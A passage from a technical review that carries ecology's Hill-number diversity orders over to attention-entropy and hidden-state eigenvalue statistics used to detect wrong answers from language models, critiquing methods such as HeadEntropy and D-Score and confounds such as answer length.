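| 1 | Exponential of Shannon entropy | No significant mean correlation | −0.11 |
| 0 | Species richness | Mean R² of 0.381 | 1.05 |
| −0.5 | None | Mean R² of 0.445 | Not tested |
| −9 | None | Largely tracks total abundance | 1.10 |

The model with order −9 fitted best. Yan and colleagues call this version "abundance effects" and conclude that the number of fish matters more than the number of species, at least in the tropics. In temperate waters the two versions gave the same effect, 1.08.

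Both studies show that the choice of order can change the sign of a result. An ecologist who used only Shannon or Simpson would have found little relationship between diversity and function, or a slightly negative one. But the evidence for low orders is weaker than it looks. Both teams calculated total function by summing individuals' contributions, which gives an index that partly counts individuals a built-in advantage in predicting the total. Roswell and colleagues also found the best order for each dataset using the same data they used to measure its performance, and 32 of the 39 datasets were about reef fish. They argue that different functions may call for different orders, and they did not set out to find a single best one.

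Some ecologists regard the predictive success of negative orders as a sign that these are meaningful measures of diversity. Hurlbert would not have accepted that argument, since it rests on a correlation. Whether predictive success is enough depends on the purpose. Any index that predicts fish biomass can be used to forecast it, even one that mostly counts fish, but such an index can't show whether variety makes a reef productive.

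### Why low orders are hard to estimate from samples

Ecologists can rarely count every animal in a community. A sample tends to miss rare species, and rare species matter most at low orders. In a random sample of 100 animals from community A, the expected number of species is 32.7, 36% below the true figure of 51. The Gini–Simpson index of such samples averages 0.738, only 1% below the true value of 0.745. Multiplying the index by n/(n − 1), where n is the sample size, removes this bias.

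No such correction can work in general for the number of species. Suppose community A had a thousand more species, each with a share of one in a billion. D₀ would be 1,051 instead of 51, but a sample of 100 animals would almost certainly look the same.

Errors in the data can inflate diversity estimates at low orders. Microbiologists often identify species from DNA sequences, and a misread sequence can look like a new species that occurs only once. Each such error adds one species at order 0 but almost nothing at order 2. *The community ecology perspective of omics data* (2022) therefore recommends orders above 1 for sparse molecular data.

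Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree recommend comparing samples that have the same coverage, which partly solves the problem. Coverage is the fraction of all individuals in the community that belong to species found in the sample. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* (2025) gives an example in which three dominant species make up 50%, 30% and 15% of a community, and a hundred others make up 0.05% each. If an ecologist observes three animals, one from each dominant species, the sample contains only 3% of the species but has a coverage of 95%. Ecologists can estimate coverage accurately from the sample itself, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing, but they cannot do the same for the true number of species. Equal coverage makes comparisons fairer, but it does not reveal the missing species, and even the last 2% of individuals in a diverse community may include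 many of them.

### From species to tokens

The sampling problem mostly disappears for attention, because the model computes a weight for every visible token and a monitor can read them all. Leinster and Cobbold's formulas assume a fully counted community, which is rare in ecology but normal here. A monitor can therefore calculate D₀.₅ as exactly as D₂, apart from rounding. The problem returns only if the builder discards data, for example by saving just the hundred largest weights of each head. Builders still have to estimate from a sample of texts how a score varies between texts, whatever the order.

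The ecological argument for negative orders does not apply to attention weights. Those orders did well partly because they reflected the total number of animals, whereas attention weights always sum to one. At very negative orders, the Hill number of an attention distribution approaches 1 divided by the smallest weight, so it depends on the token the head attends to least. At low orders, however, the number of visible tokens can confound comparisons in a similar way. A longer text gives a head more tokens to spread its weight over, much as a larger sample of animals contains more species.

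Tokens are also less clearly distinct from one another than species are, so the effective number of tokens is not an effective number of distinct ideas or sources. A text can repeat a word, and a tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) may divide one name into several pieces. If a different tokeniser splits the word with the largest weight into two tokens, the effective number of tokens at order infinity can double, as it did for the reclassified species, even though the head still uses the same information.

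Hurlbert's advice to look for a direct meaning applies here, although the encounter probability fits poorly because an attention head takes a weighted average of tokens rather than comparing two picked at random. For an average, the sum of squared weights has a different meaning. If the information from each token varies independently and by the same amount, the variance of the weighted average is the variance for one token multiplied by p₁² + p₂² + …. A head with a D₂ of 3.9 then reduces random variation as much as a plain average over 3.9 tokens would. This is only an approximation, since information from neighbouring tokens is rarely independent, but it gives a builder who cares about averaging a reason to choose order 2.

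The largest difference from ecology is that a monitor's builder measures the diversity of attention to detect an event, such as a wrong answer, and not for its own sake. The builder can use labelled cases to measure how well each order detects that event. Newman and Peres-Neto's argument therefore has less force here, because builders can settle much of the choice with evidence. They still have to make value judgements about which events to look for and how many false alarms to accept.

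The 39 datasets suggest two precautions for such tests. The first is to check that the relationship between the statistic and the outcome has the same direction at other orders and on other tasks. The builder of a training-free statistic such as HeadEntropy fixes that direction in advance, so if the relationship reverses, as it did between bees and some of the trees, the monitor flags the wrong cases. The second is to check what a successful order is measuring. A builder can compare it with the number of visible tokens alone to see whether the score predicts wrong answers only because they tend to follow longer prompts.

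## Choosing the order of entropy for attention

Builders of attention monitors usually fix the order of entropy in advance, though they could use labelled examples to choose it. HeadEntropy uses order 2 because of a mathematical argument about how training changes attention. Two other methods from 2026 use Shannon entropy, which is order 1, without comparing it with alternatives.

### What each order responds to

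Suppose an attention head gives 40% of its weight to one token, 8% to each of five others, and 0.2% to each of a hundred more. The table shows the effective number of tokens at four orders, before and after three separate changes. When the top token's weight rises, the other weights shrink in proportion.

| Order | Original | Faint weight gathers on 20 tokens instead of 100 | Middle weight gathers on 2 tokens instead of 5 | Top token rises from 40% to 60% |
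|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.5 | 16.4 (−61%) | 36.0 (−15%) | 31.1 (−27%) |
| 1 | 13.7 | 10.0 (−28%) | 9.5 (−31%) | 7.2 (−48%) |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5.2 (−1%) | 4.2 (−20%) | 2.7 (−49%) |
| ∞ | 2.5 | 2.5 (0%) | 2.5 (0%) | 1.7 (−33%) |

*Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the usual rule of thumb, which gives the right direction for these changes but not their size. A fifth of this head's attention weight is spread thinly over many tokens, yet the entropy of order 2 hardly changes when that fifth is concentrated on far fewer tokens.

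Shannon entropy responds to all three changes, so it is a reasonable choice for a builder who does not know which change to expect. But its value does not show which change took place. Gathering the faint weight and gathering the middle weight give nearly the same result, 10.0 and 9.5.

A large percentage change can also be hard to detect. If the faint weights vary a lot between ordinary texts, a 61% fall at order 0.5 may be within the normal range, while a 20% fall at order 2 may stand out.

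The choice of order matters more when a head has an attention sink, meaning it places much of its weight on the first token. If the first token takes 90%, spreading the other 10% evenly over a hundred tokens instead of giving it all to one raises the Gini–Simpson index (order 2) only from 0.18 to 0.19, but raises Shannon entropy (order 1) from 0.33 to 0.79. A builder who prefers order 2 can make it more sensitive to this difference by leaving out the first token and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one.

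### The argument for order 2 in HeadEntropy

Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, apply the sum of squared shares to a model's next-token probabilities. They interpret it as the chance that a randomly drawn token is correct, assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. This interpretation does not carry over to attention weights, because they are not guesses. Ostmeier and colleagues instead derive the sum from the softmax function.

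Softmax turns relevance scores x₁, x₂ and so on into weights:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …).

If token i's own score rises slightly, its weight rises at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the score of another token j rises, the weight of token i falls at the rate pᵢpⱼ. The matrix that holds all these rates is called the Jacobian. Its trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal, adds up each token's response to its own score:

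p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

The last step uses the fact that the weights sum to one. The result is the Gini–Simpson index.

A head with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has a trace of 0.06, and raising the top token's score by 0.1 adds about 0.003 to that token's weight. A head with four equal weights has a trace of 0.75, and the same rise in one token's score adds about 0.019 to that token's weight.

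Ostmeier and colleagues then assume that a correct answer relies on associations that appeared often in the model's training data. Training has settled the attention patterns that carry these associations, so another update would barely change them. If many heads are still easy to change while the model answers, the answer probably relies on something that training did not settle. A high trace should therefore predict a wrong answer.

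They tested part of this argument on five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 1,000 trivia questions with the correct answers and recorded both the trace and the probability that the model assigned to the answer. Between checkpoints, they compared the 10% of questions whose answers had gained the most probability with the middle 80%. The trace fell further for the questions that the model had learned at all four transitions. The average difference was 0.0035, which is very unlikely to be chance but is small for an index that runs from 0 to 1. For the bottom 10% of questions, whose answers had gained the least probability or lost the most, the trace changed about as much as it did for the middle group.

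### How far the argument supports order 2

The test shows that attention becomes slightly more concentrated on a question as the model learns its answer. Shannon entropy might well have fallen too, but Ostmeier and colleagues do not report it, so the test does not show that order 2 is the best way to measure this change.

The derivation also depends on using the trace to measure how movable a head is. As Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge, there is no single definition of a "large" Jacobian. Another common measure is the largest eigenvalue, which gives the greatest distance that the weights can move when the scores move by one unit of distance, to a first approximation. For a head that divides its weight equally among n tokens, the trace is 1 − 1/n but the largest eigenvalue is 1/n:

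| Equal tokens | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The head with fifty tokens is the easiest to move when measured by the trace and the hardest when measured by the largest eigenvalue. Its trace is high because the trace adds up 49 independent directions in which the weights can move, each by very little. Some other measures agree with the trace. For example, a small random change to every score shifts about 1.4 times as much weight between tokens in the fifty-token head as in the two-token head. The right measure depends on how real training updates change the scores, which the derivation does not specify. Ostmeier and colleagues also note that the size of an update depends on the gradient that reaches each head, which they do not measure.

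Heads that attend widely for a good reason pose a further difficulty. The trace depends only on how spread out the weights are, so a head that has learned to take a broad average counts as unsettled however long it was trained.

An experiment comparing different orders could make up for these gaps in the theory, but the ablations do not vary the order. They vary the layers, the pooling over tokens, the type of probe, its regularisation, the amount of training data and the sampling temperature. The derivation is a good reason to try order 2 and to expect wide attention to accompany errors, but it gives no reason to expect order 2 to outperform order 1.

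### How well HeadEntropy predicts wrong answers

Without training, HeadEntropy reached a mean AUROC of 0.736 across datasets covering trivia, questions that require combining several passages, medical exams, fact-checking and mathematics. The next best untrained method, a similarity statistic also computed from attention, reached 0.685.

The results varied more between models than this average suggests:

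| Model | HeadEntropy average | Best other untrained score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.762 (the model's stated confidence) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.769 (attention similarity) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.691 (attention similarity) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.773 (ICR, a measure of information flow) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.723 (entropy of the next-token probabilities) |

HeadEntropy performs close to chance on Llama-3.1-8B, the only one of the five models that does not write out its reasoning before answering. Ostmeier and colleagues leave the cause as an open question. HeadEntropy's average score did not fall below chance for any model. ICR, which did best on Gemma, scored 0.271 on Qwen3-1.7B, so a monitor that used it there would mostly have flagged correct answers.

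But Llama's attention does contain useful information. When Ostmeier and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the separate values for each head, it reached 0.879 on trivia, 0.858 on multi-passage questions and 0.739 on medical questions. The plain average loses most of this information. Perhaps wide attention accompanies errors in some of Llama's heads and correct answers in others, or perhaps only a few heads are informative and averaging them with the rest hides their signal.

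Training helps much less on unfamiliar data. Across the models, a probe on the per-head values averaged 0.867 when trained and tested on the same dataset. Its score fell by 0.131 on a different dataset, making it no better than the untrained average. Probes on hidden states started at 0.868 but fell by 0.299. The paper gives inconsistent scores for these probes after transfer, with 0.739 in the main text and 0.62 in an appendix, which is closer to what the reported drop implies. If the lower figure is correct, the untrained HeadEntropy average clearly outperforms hidden-state probes on new data rather than just matching them.

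### What happens when a monitor averages the index over heads

The builder has to choose a scale as well as an order, because averaging the Gini–Simpson index across heads can rank texts differently from averaging effective numbers. Two heads with 2 and 50 effective tokens at order 2 have a mean index of 0.74, and two heads with 4 each have a mean of 0.75. HeadEntropy would therefore rate the even pair as slightly more suspicious, although its mean effective number is 4, compared with 26 for the uneven pair.

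The reason is the index's ceiling of 1. The next table shows what one head adds to the total when its effective number doubles.

| Quantity averaged | From 2 to 4 effective tokens | From 50 to 100 effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Rényi entropy of order 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Effective number | 2 | 50 |

With the Gini–Simpson index, one narrow head that doubles its spread counts as much as 25 wide heads that double theirs. With effective numbers, a wide head's doubling counts 25 times as much as a narrow head's. The Rényi entropy is the logarithm of the effective number, so every doubling raises it by the same amount.

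If the argument about training is right, averaging the trace makes sense, because the total movability of a model's heads is the sum of their traces. But the trace also compresses differences among the heads that spread their attention most widely, and those differences may matter. When Ostmeier and colleagues followed OLMo-2-1B through training, the heads with the highest entropy were the most useful to a trained probe. Averaging the Rényi entropy instead would be an easy comparison, but the published ablations do not include it.

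### Shannon entropy at the first block

The highest published score here for a Shannon-based attention monitor comes from a much simpler design. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions paired with ready-made answers, some true and some false. Aiersilan computed the Shannon entropy of each head's attention at the answer's last token, averaged it over the heads in one layer, and treated high entropy as a sign that the answer was false.

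On HaluEval-QA, where each question comes with a passage of evidence, entropy at the first block reached an AUROC of 0.941 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.902 for Mistral-7B and 0.866 for Qwen2.5-7B. On three datasets without such a passage, the best of the three blocks tested (first, middle and last) reached only 0.489 to 0.774. Aiersilan's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports an answer, and that there is nothing specific to attend to without a passage.

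That explanation may be partly right, but answer length could produce much of the result. *HaluEval* (2023) instructed a model to write false answers only about five words longer than the true ones, but according to *Chainpoll* (2023), the false answers average 66 characters and the true ones 14. About 90% of the true answers have fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. A rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore catch 95% of the false answers and wrongly flag about 10% of the true ones. Its AUROC would be about 0.925, which is higher than that of first-block entropy on two of the three models.

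The problem extends beyond this dataset. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answer length alone often matches or beats more sophisticated detectors of false answers. Aiersilan used raw entropy and did not compare it with length. Some other methods, such as the one in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), at least divide entropy by its maximum.

Another reason for doubt is that the signal appears at the first block, where the model has not yet mixed information between tokens. Attention scores there depend only on the tokens and their positions. A head in this block can match a name in the answer to the same name in the passage, but it cannot detect whether the passage supports a claim. It may also respond to whether the answer ends in a name or a full stop. Comparing true and false answers of equal length would help separate these explanations.

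For HeadEntropy, by contrast, Ostmeier and colleagues found that the middle layers contributed most to their trained probes. The two methods also differ in entropy order, task and the tokens they use, so we can't tell from these results whether the best order changes with depth.

### Dispersion across layers

Averaging over layers can also hide differences between them. If a two-layer model has attention entropies of 1 and 3 on one text, and of 2 and 2 on another, the mean is 2 both times. More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, propose measuring the standard deviation across layers, which is 1 for the first text and 0 for the second. They hypothesize that attention stays steady through the layers when the model reasons soundly and becomes erratic when it does not.

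The calculation starts by averaging the Shannon entropy over the attention heads in each layer at each step of the answer. The standard deviation of these layer averages gives the dispersion at that step, which is then averaged over the whole answer. The paper calls this measure "temporal", but it compares layers within each step and does not measure change over time.

More and Pawar combined the dispersion with three other attention features, including the mean and maximum entropy, in a logistic regression that predicts wrong answers to mathematics problems. They compared it with a second regression that uses features of the model's output probabilities.

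| Test set | Model | AUROC from output features | AUROC from attention features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.690 | 0.699 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.626 | 0.675 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.582 | 0.658 |

The gains are consistent but come from small tests on a single model family, and the largest gain was measured on 254 problems. The gains are also for the whole set of attention features, so they do not show how much the dispersion adds by itself. The dispersion can be computed without labels, but the reported scores come from a classifier that needs them.

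In the regression for the 3B model, a high maximum entropy predicted failure, while the mean entropy had the opposite sign. HeadEntropy assumes that a high mean predicts failure. Both can be true, because a coefficient describes the effect of one feature with the others held constant. Two answers with the same maximum can have different means because one has a brief spike and the other has high entropy throughout, and here the spike seems to be the worse sign. But a builder who decides in advance whether high entropy predicts failure or success should check that choice separately for each summary.

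### Experiments that vary the order

The closest thing to a sweep of orders for detection concerns a model's outputs, not its internal states. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, wanted image classifiers to recognise pictures of things outside the 1,000 classes they knew. They scored the classifier's probabilities with

p₁^γ(1 − p₁)^γ + p₂^γ(1 − p₂)^γ + …

and tried exponents γ from 0.1 to 0.9. This is not a Hill number, but for small probabilities each term is nearly p^γ, so γ acts much like the order. Lower exponents did better on average, and they settled on 0.1. Their comparisons with two familiar scores also favour low orders:

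| Score | Corresponding order | AUROC, BiT classifier | AUROC, Swin classifier | Mean AUROC, four other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | ∞ | 0.770 | 0.876 | 0.812 |
| Shannon entropy | 1 | 0.786 | 0.896 | 0.826 |
| GEN with γ = 0.1 | About 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.915 | 0.858 |

A better AUROC did not always mean that fewer unfamiliar images were wrongly accepted. When Liu and colleagues set BiT's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, GEN accepted 81.0% of unfamiliar ones and Shannon entropy accepted 80.9%.

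The low exponent also caused a problem that ecologists would recognise, because it gave very rare classes too much weight. At γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of one in a million contributes half as much as a class with a probability of one in a thousand. Random variation among hundreds of negligible classes can then dominate the score. Liu and colleagues therefore kept only the 100 most probable classes.

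Low-order attention entropy would have the same problem in long texts. Suppose a head places 99% of its weight on one token and spreads the other 1% evenly over 10,000 tokens. The effective number of tokens is 1.2 at order 1 but 121 at order 0.5.

Low orders worked for GEN because training pushes a classifier to put all of its probability on one class, so even a little probability elsewhere may indicate an unfamiliar image. This reason does not apply to attention, since training does not push every attention head to put all of its weight on one token. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that even for classifiers, the best kind of detector changed with the classifier's architecture and with how unfamiliar the images were.

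*Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning* (Aizawa and Igaue, 2026) does vary the order of entropy for attention, though its purpose is to speed up vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Patches with concentrated attention tended to show the object, while those with diffuse attention, and so high entropy, tended to show the background, so the method discards the high-entropy patches. The experiments tested orders 1, 2, 5 and 10 with two model sizes, three datasets and seven settings for the share of patches to keep.

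No order was consistently best. Order 1 gave the highest accuracy of the four in 7 of the 42 combinations, order 2 in 9, and orders 5 and 10 in 13 each. Aizawa and Igaue conclude that users should tune the order to the task and to the share of patches they keep.

In their results, accuracy under the four orders never differed by more than about 1.1 percentage points for general images, but the gap reached 16 points for aircraft models. Much of that larger gap may be noise. With Shannon entropy, the smaller model's accuracy on aircraft rose from 68.4% to 74.7% when it kept 40% of the patches instead of 50%. Discarding more of the image should not help that much, so the rise probably reflects variation between training runs. Aizawa and Igaue give only one accuracy figure for each combination, so it is hard to tell whether an order is better or a run was lucky.

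Pruning is also a less demanding use of the statistic than monitoring. The statistic only has to rank patches within one image, and the model can adapt to the loss of patches during fine-tuning. A monitor has to compare scores from different texts against one threshold, and the model stays fixed.

No published experiment appears to vary the order of attention entropy in a monitor of a language model while holding everything else fixed. Comparing HeadEntropy with a Shannon-based monitor would not isolate the effect of order, because the Gini–Simpson index and Shannon entropy also differ in scale, which affects any average over heads. A fair test would use Rényi entropy for every order, with the same heads, tokens and texts. It should include orders below 1, which Aizawa and Igaue did not try, and repeat the comparison with the first token left out.

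## Choosing a statistic for the geometry of hidden states

Attention weights sum to one, so a builder can put them directly into the formula for a Hill number. Hidden states are lists of positive and negative numbers, not shares of a total, but a builder can derive shares by measuring how a text's hidden states spread over different directions.

### From hidden states to shares

Suppose a text has m tokens and each hidden state at the chosen layer has d numbers. Stacking the hidden states gives a matrix H with m rows and d columns. Multiplying H by its own transpose gives the Gram matrix,

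G = HHᵀ,

which has m rows and m columns. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the hidden states of tokens i and j. It is large if both vectors are long and point in similar directions. The diagonal holds the squared length of each vector.

G has m eigenvalues, λ₁, …, λₘ, none of them negative. Each positive eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states and equals the sum of the tokens' squared components along that direction. These directions are perpendicular to one another. The eigenvalues add up to the total squared length of the hidden states, so dividing each one by this total gives shares that sum to one.

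For example, the hidden states (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) of two tokens both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.8. Their Gram matrix has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) and eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, so the eigenvalues' shares of their sum are 0.9 and 0.1. Perpendicular vectors of equal length would give 0.5 and 0.5, and identical vectors would give 1 and 0.

Most monitors that use these shares rely on the same hypothesis. According to *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026), hidden states concentrate along a few dominant directions when a model gives a coherent response and scatter across many when the response is uncertain or incoherent. If so, evenly spread shares would be a warning sign.

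The eigenvalues leave out the directions in which the hidden states point, which a probe can use. Rotating all the hidden states together changes their directions but not the dot products between them, so the eigenvalues stay the same. A probe can learn that a particular direction goes with harmful requests, but a statistic of the eigenvalues depends only on how much of the text lies along each direction, whichever directions those are.

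### Statistics of the eigenvalues

The matrix entropy of order q is the Rényi entropy of the eigenvalue shares, so its exponential is a Hill number, here an effective number of directions. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use it to compare how strongly the layers of a model compress a text. At order 1 it becomes the Shannon entropy of the shares, which physicists call von Neumann entropy. (An appendix to *Layer by Layer* states that small eigenvalues contribute more at higher orders, but the opposite is true.)

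The participation ratio is the Hill number of order 2:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

It takes little computation because the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of G, so there is no need to find the eigenvalues themselves. For the two tokens above, the statistic is 2²/(1 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 1) = 1.22.

Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007, is also the exponential of a Shannon entropy, but it uses the singular values of H. These are the square roots of the eigenvalues of G, so their shares are more even. The two tokens have shares of 0.75 and 0.25 on this scale, which gives an effective rank of 1.75. The exponential of their order-1 matrix entropy is 1.38. This example shows that the inequality runs opposite to the one Skean and colleagues present as a theorem, which says that effective rank can never be the larger of the two.

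The log-determinant score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues:

(ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + … + ln λₘ) / m.

The determinant of G is the product of its eigenvalues, and its square root is the volume of the box whose edges are the hidden states. Unlike the other statistics, this score uses the eigenvalues rather than their shares, so it rises if all the hidden states get longer. It also gives every eigenvalue's logarithm the same weight, however small the eigenvalue.

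In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) count directions instead of averaging over them. Their score is the number of singular values that are at least 1/τ times the largest, where τ is a tolerance that the builder sets on validation data. A high score means a higher risk of a false or unsupported claim. They argue that a model may represent both the claim and the evidence against it, and that the evidence adds directions. They prove that if this conflict adds k perpendicular directions that are strong enough, the score rises by at least k. They acknowledge that a true but complicated text can also add directions.

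### Very small and very large eigenvalues

Suppose a text of four tokens has eigenvalues of 5, 3, 1.9 and 0.1. The table shows what happens when only the smallest one shrinks.

| Statistic | Smallest is 0.1 | Smallest is one millionth | Smallest is one trillionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant score | 0.26 | −2.62 | −6.07 |
| Matrix entropy, order 1 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Effective rank | 3.44 | 2.95 | 2.94 |
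| Participation ratio | 2.66 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| D-Score with τ = 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The log-determinant score collapses, while the entropy falls by about 4% and then stops. As λ shrinks, the derivative of ln λ, which is 1/λ, grows faster than the derivative of p^q for any order q above 0. The log-determinant is therefore more sensitive to faint directions than any of the Hill numbers that ecologists normally use.

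An eigenvalue gets this small when one hidden state is almost a linear combination of the others, for example when a text repeats itself. An exact duplicate makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity. The same happens when a text has more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions (4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B), because the vectors can't all be linearly independent.

Entropy has the opposite weakness. If 101 perpendicular hidden states all have length 1 and one of them grows to length 100, the log-determinant score rises only from 0 to 0.09. The effective number of directions at order 1 drops from 101 to 1.1, and the D-Score with τ = 10 drops from 101 to 1.

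Real models have first tokens like this. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that the first token's hidden state becomes enormous in the middle layers of several models, at the same depth where matrix entropy drops and attention sinks appear. They also proved that the largest share must be at least c/(c + 1), where c is the first token's squared length divided by the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. In the example, c is 100 and the bound is 0.99.

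In Llama 3 8B, matrix entropy normally falls to 0.02 bits. Removing the contribution that makes the first token's hidden state so large kept entropy at 0.4–0.5 bits and eliminated the attention sinks. So in these layers, matrix entropy mostly measures how large the first token's hidden state is compared with those of the other tokens. Leaving out the first token, as for attention entropy, lets the statistic respond to the rest of the text.

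### The Vendi score

Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same mathematics by starting from ecology. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduces a measure of the diversity of a collection, such as a set of generated images, that doesn't require sorting the items into species first. The user supplies a similarity function that gives 1 for any item compared with itself. The similarities between n items form a matrix, and the eigenvalues of that matrix divided by n sum to 1. The Vendi score is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these eigenvalues. It ranges from 1, when all the items are identical, to n, when they are completely dissimilar.

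Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extend the Vendi score to every order q. They prove that if any two items are either identical or completely dissimilar, the eigenvalues are the shares of each kind of item, and the Vendi scores are ordinary Hill numbers. For example, ten items with five of one kind, three of another and two of a third give eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In all other cases, the scores are Hill numbers that account for similarity.

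The natural measure of similarity between hidden states is their dot product after scaling each vector to length 1. The Vendi score of order q is then the exponential of the matrix entropy of order q. The two tokens with a dot product of 0.8 count as 1.38 tokens at order 1 and 1.22 at order 2. Leinster and Cobbold's formula, which also allows for similarity, gives 1.11 at every order, so the two measures are not interchangeable. The Vendi score counts a vector and its exact opposite as a single item, because both lie along the same line. If a model represented "true" and "false" as opposite vectors, the score could not distinguish a text that mixed them from one that used only "true".

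Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders of 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generated images, because low orders are sensitive to rare kinds of image. They recommend order infinity for detecting duplicates. The similarity function can matter as much as the order. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports that 73 websites amount to 12.0 effective designs at order 2 when the comparison uses whole pages, but 16.3 when it uses only the top of each page.

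### Three statistics and five kinds of faulty answer

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested which faults in an answer change these statistics. They began with 550 questions with numerical answers: 400 multiplications, 70 dates of historical events and 80 counts of how often a word occurs in a list. Each correct response repeats the question and gives the answer, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438."

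The researchers then altered the text to create five kinds of fault, each at three levels of severity. Llama-3.1-8B read the finished text, so it processed faulty answers that it had not written. At every layer, Yeats and colleagues computed the log-determinant score and the matrix entropy of order 1. (The name "von Neumann entropy" belongs to order 1, although a footnote gives it to order 2.) They also computed an attention score, the average logarithm of each token's attention weight on itself. They treated a high value of any of the three as a sign of a fault.

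The table gives the AUROC for the most severe level of each fault, on a mixture of 225 questions from all three subjects.

| Fault | How the researchers created it | Log-determinant | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Changed the number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Under-confident | Put "not" before the number | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Irrelevant | Swapped in a question from another subject | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
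| Incoherent | Gave the response four times with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Incomplete | Cut off the response after 70% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The log-determinant and matrix entropy are computed from the same eigenvalues, but they give opposite results for the last two faults. A monitor that flags high log-determinants would miss nearly all the incoherent answers. One that flags high entropy would catch those but miss most of the incomplete answers.

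Each figure comes from whichever of the 32 layers gave the highest AUROC. For matrix entropy, that was layer 1 for incoherent answers and layer 31 for incomplete ones, so a monitor that reads only one layer would not match every figure in the column. The high figures are therefore somewhat optimistic. The low ones are more conclusive, because a best-layer AUROC of only 0.03 means that the log-determinant tends to be lower for incoherent answers than for normal ones at every layer. Flagging unusually low values as well as high ones would catch the incoherent answers but raise more false alarms.

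The label "under-confident" is questionable at this level because putting "not" before a correct number makes the sentence false, while the milder versions used "probably" and "maybe".

The poor results for incorrect answers come partly from mixing subjects. Both hidden-state statistics differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. On multiplication alone, both reached 0.92. Yeats and colleagues propose a correction for the differences between subjects.

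Repetition probably explains why the log-determinant fell for incoherent answers. Four copies of nearly the same sentence produce many similar hidden states, and therefore many small eigenvalues. These monitors are based on the hypothesis that incoherent answers have scattered hidden states, but an answer that contradicts itself in the same words four times may scatter them very little.

### Answer length as an explanation

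Matrix entropy may have separated these faults partly by length, though this is an inference because Yeats and colleagues did not vary length separately. Like attention entropy, matrix entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens, and their formula does not divide by this limit. The incoherent responses were about four times as long as the correct ones, and the incomplete responses were shorter. If entropy simply rose with length, it would flag the incoherent responses and rate the incomplete ones as safer than the correct ones, which is what happened.

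Entropy is usually far below this ceiling when the matrix includes a first token whose hidden state has a very large norm, but it can still grow with the number of tokens. If the first hidden state has 100 times the norm of each of the others and all are perpendicular, entropy is 0.03 for 30 tokens and 0.09 for 90.

The results for the separate subjects also fit this explanation. These are the AUROCs for matrix entropy:

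| Subject | "Not" added | Response given four times | Response cut to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| History | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Counting | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The multiplication questions all have nearly the same length, so adding one word makes a text longer than almost all the correct ones, and a cut makes it shorter than almost all of them. The counting questions contain lists of 3 to 12 words, so their lengths vary much more and can hide the effect of a cut. Giving the response four times adds enough text to outweigh these differences in every subject.

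Length cannot explain everything, because matrix entropy still reached 0.92 on wrong products, which usually have as many digits as the right ones. A simple control would be to repeat the same correct response four times. If matrix entropy flagged that text as strongly as the contradictory one, it would be detecting length or repetition rather than incoherence.

*The Illusion of Progress* provides separate evidence, based on model-generated answers. It reports how closely three eigenvalue statistics correlate with answer length and how well they detect wrong answers to questions from three datasets. One of these statistics, EigenScore, is a log-determinant computed across several answers to the same question.

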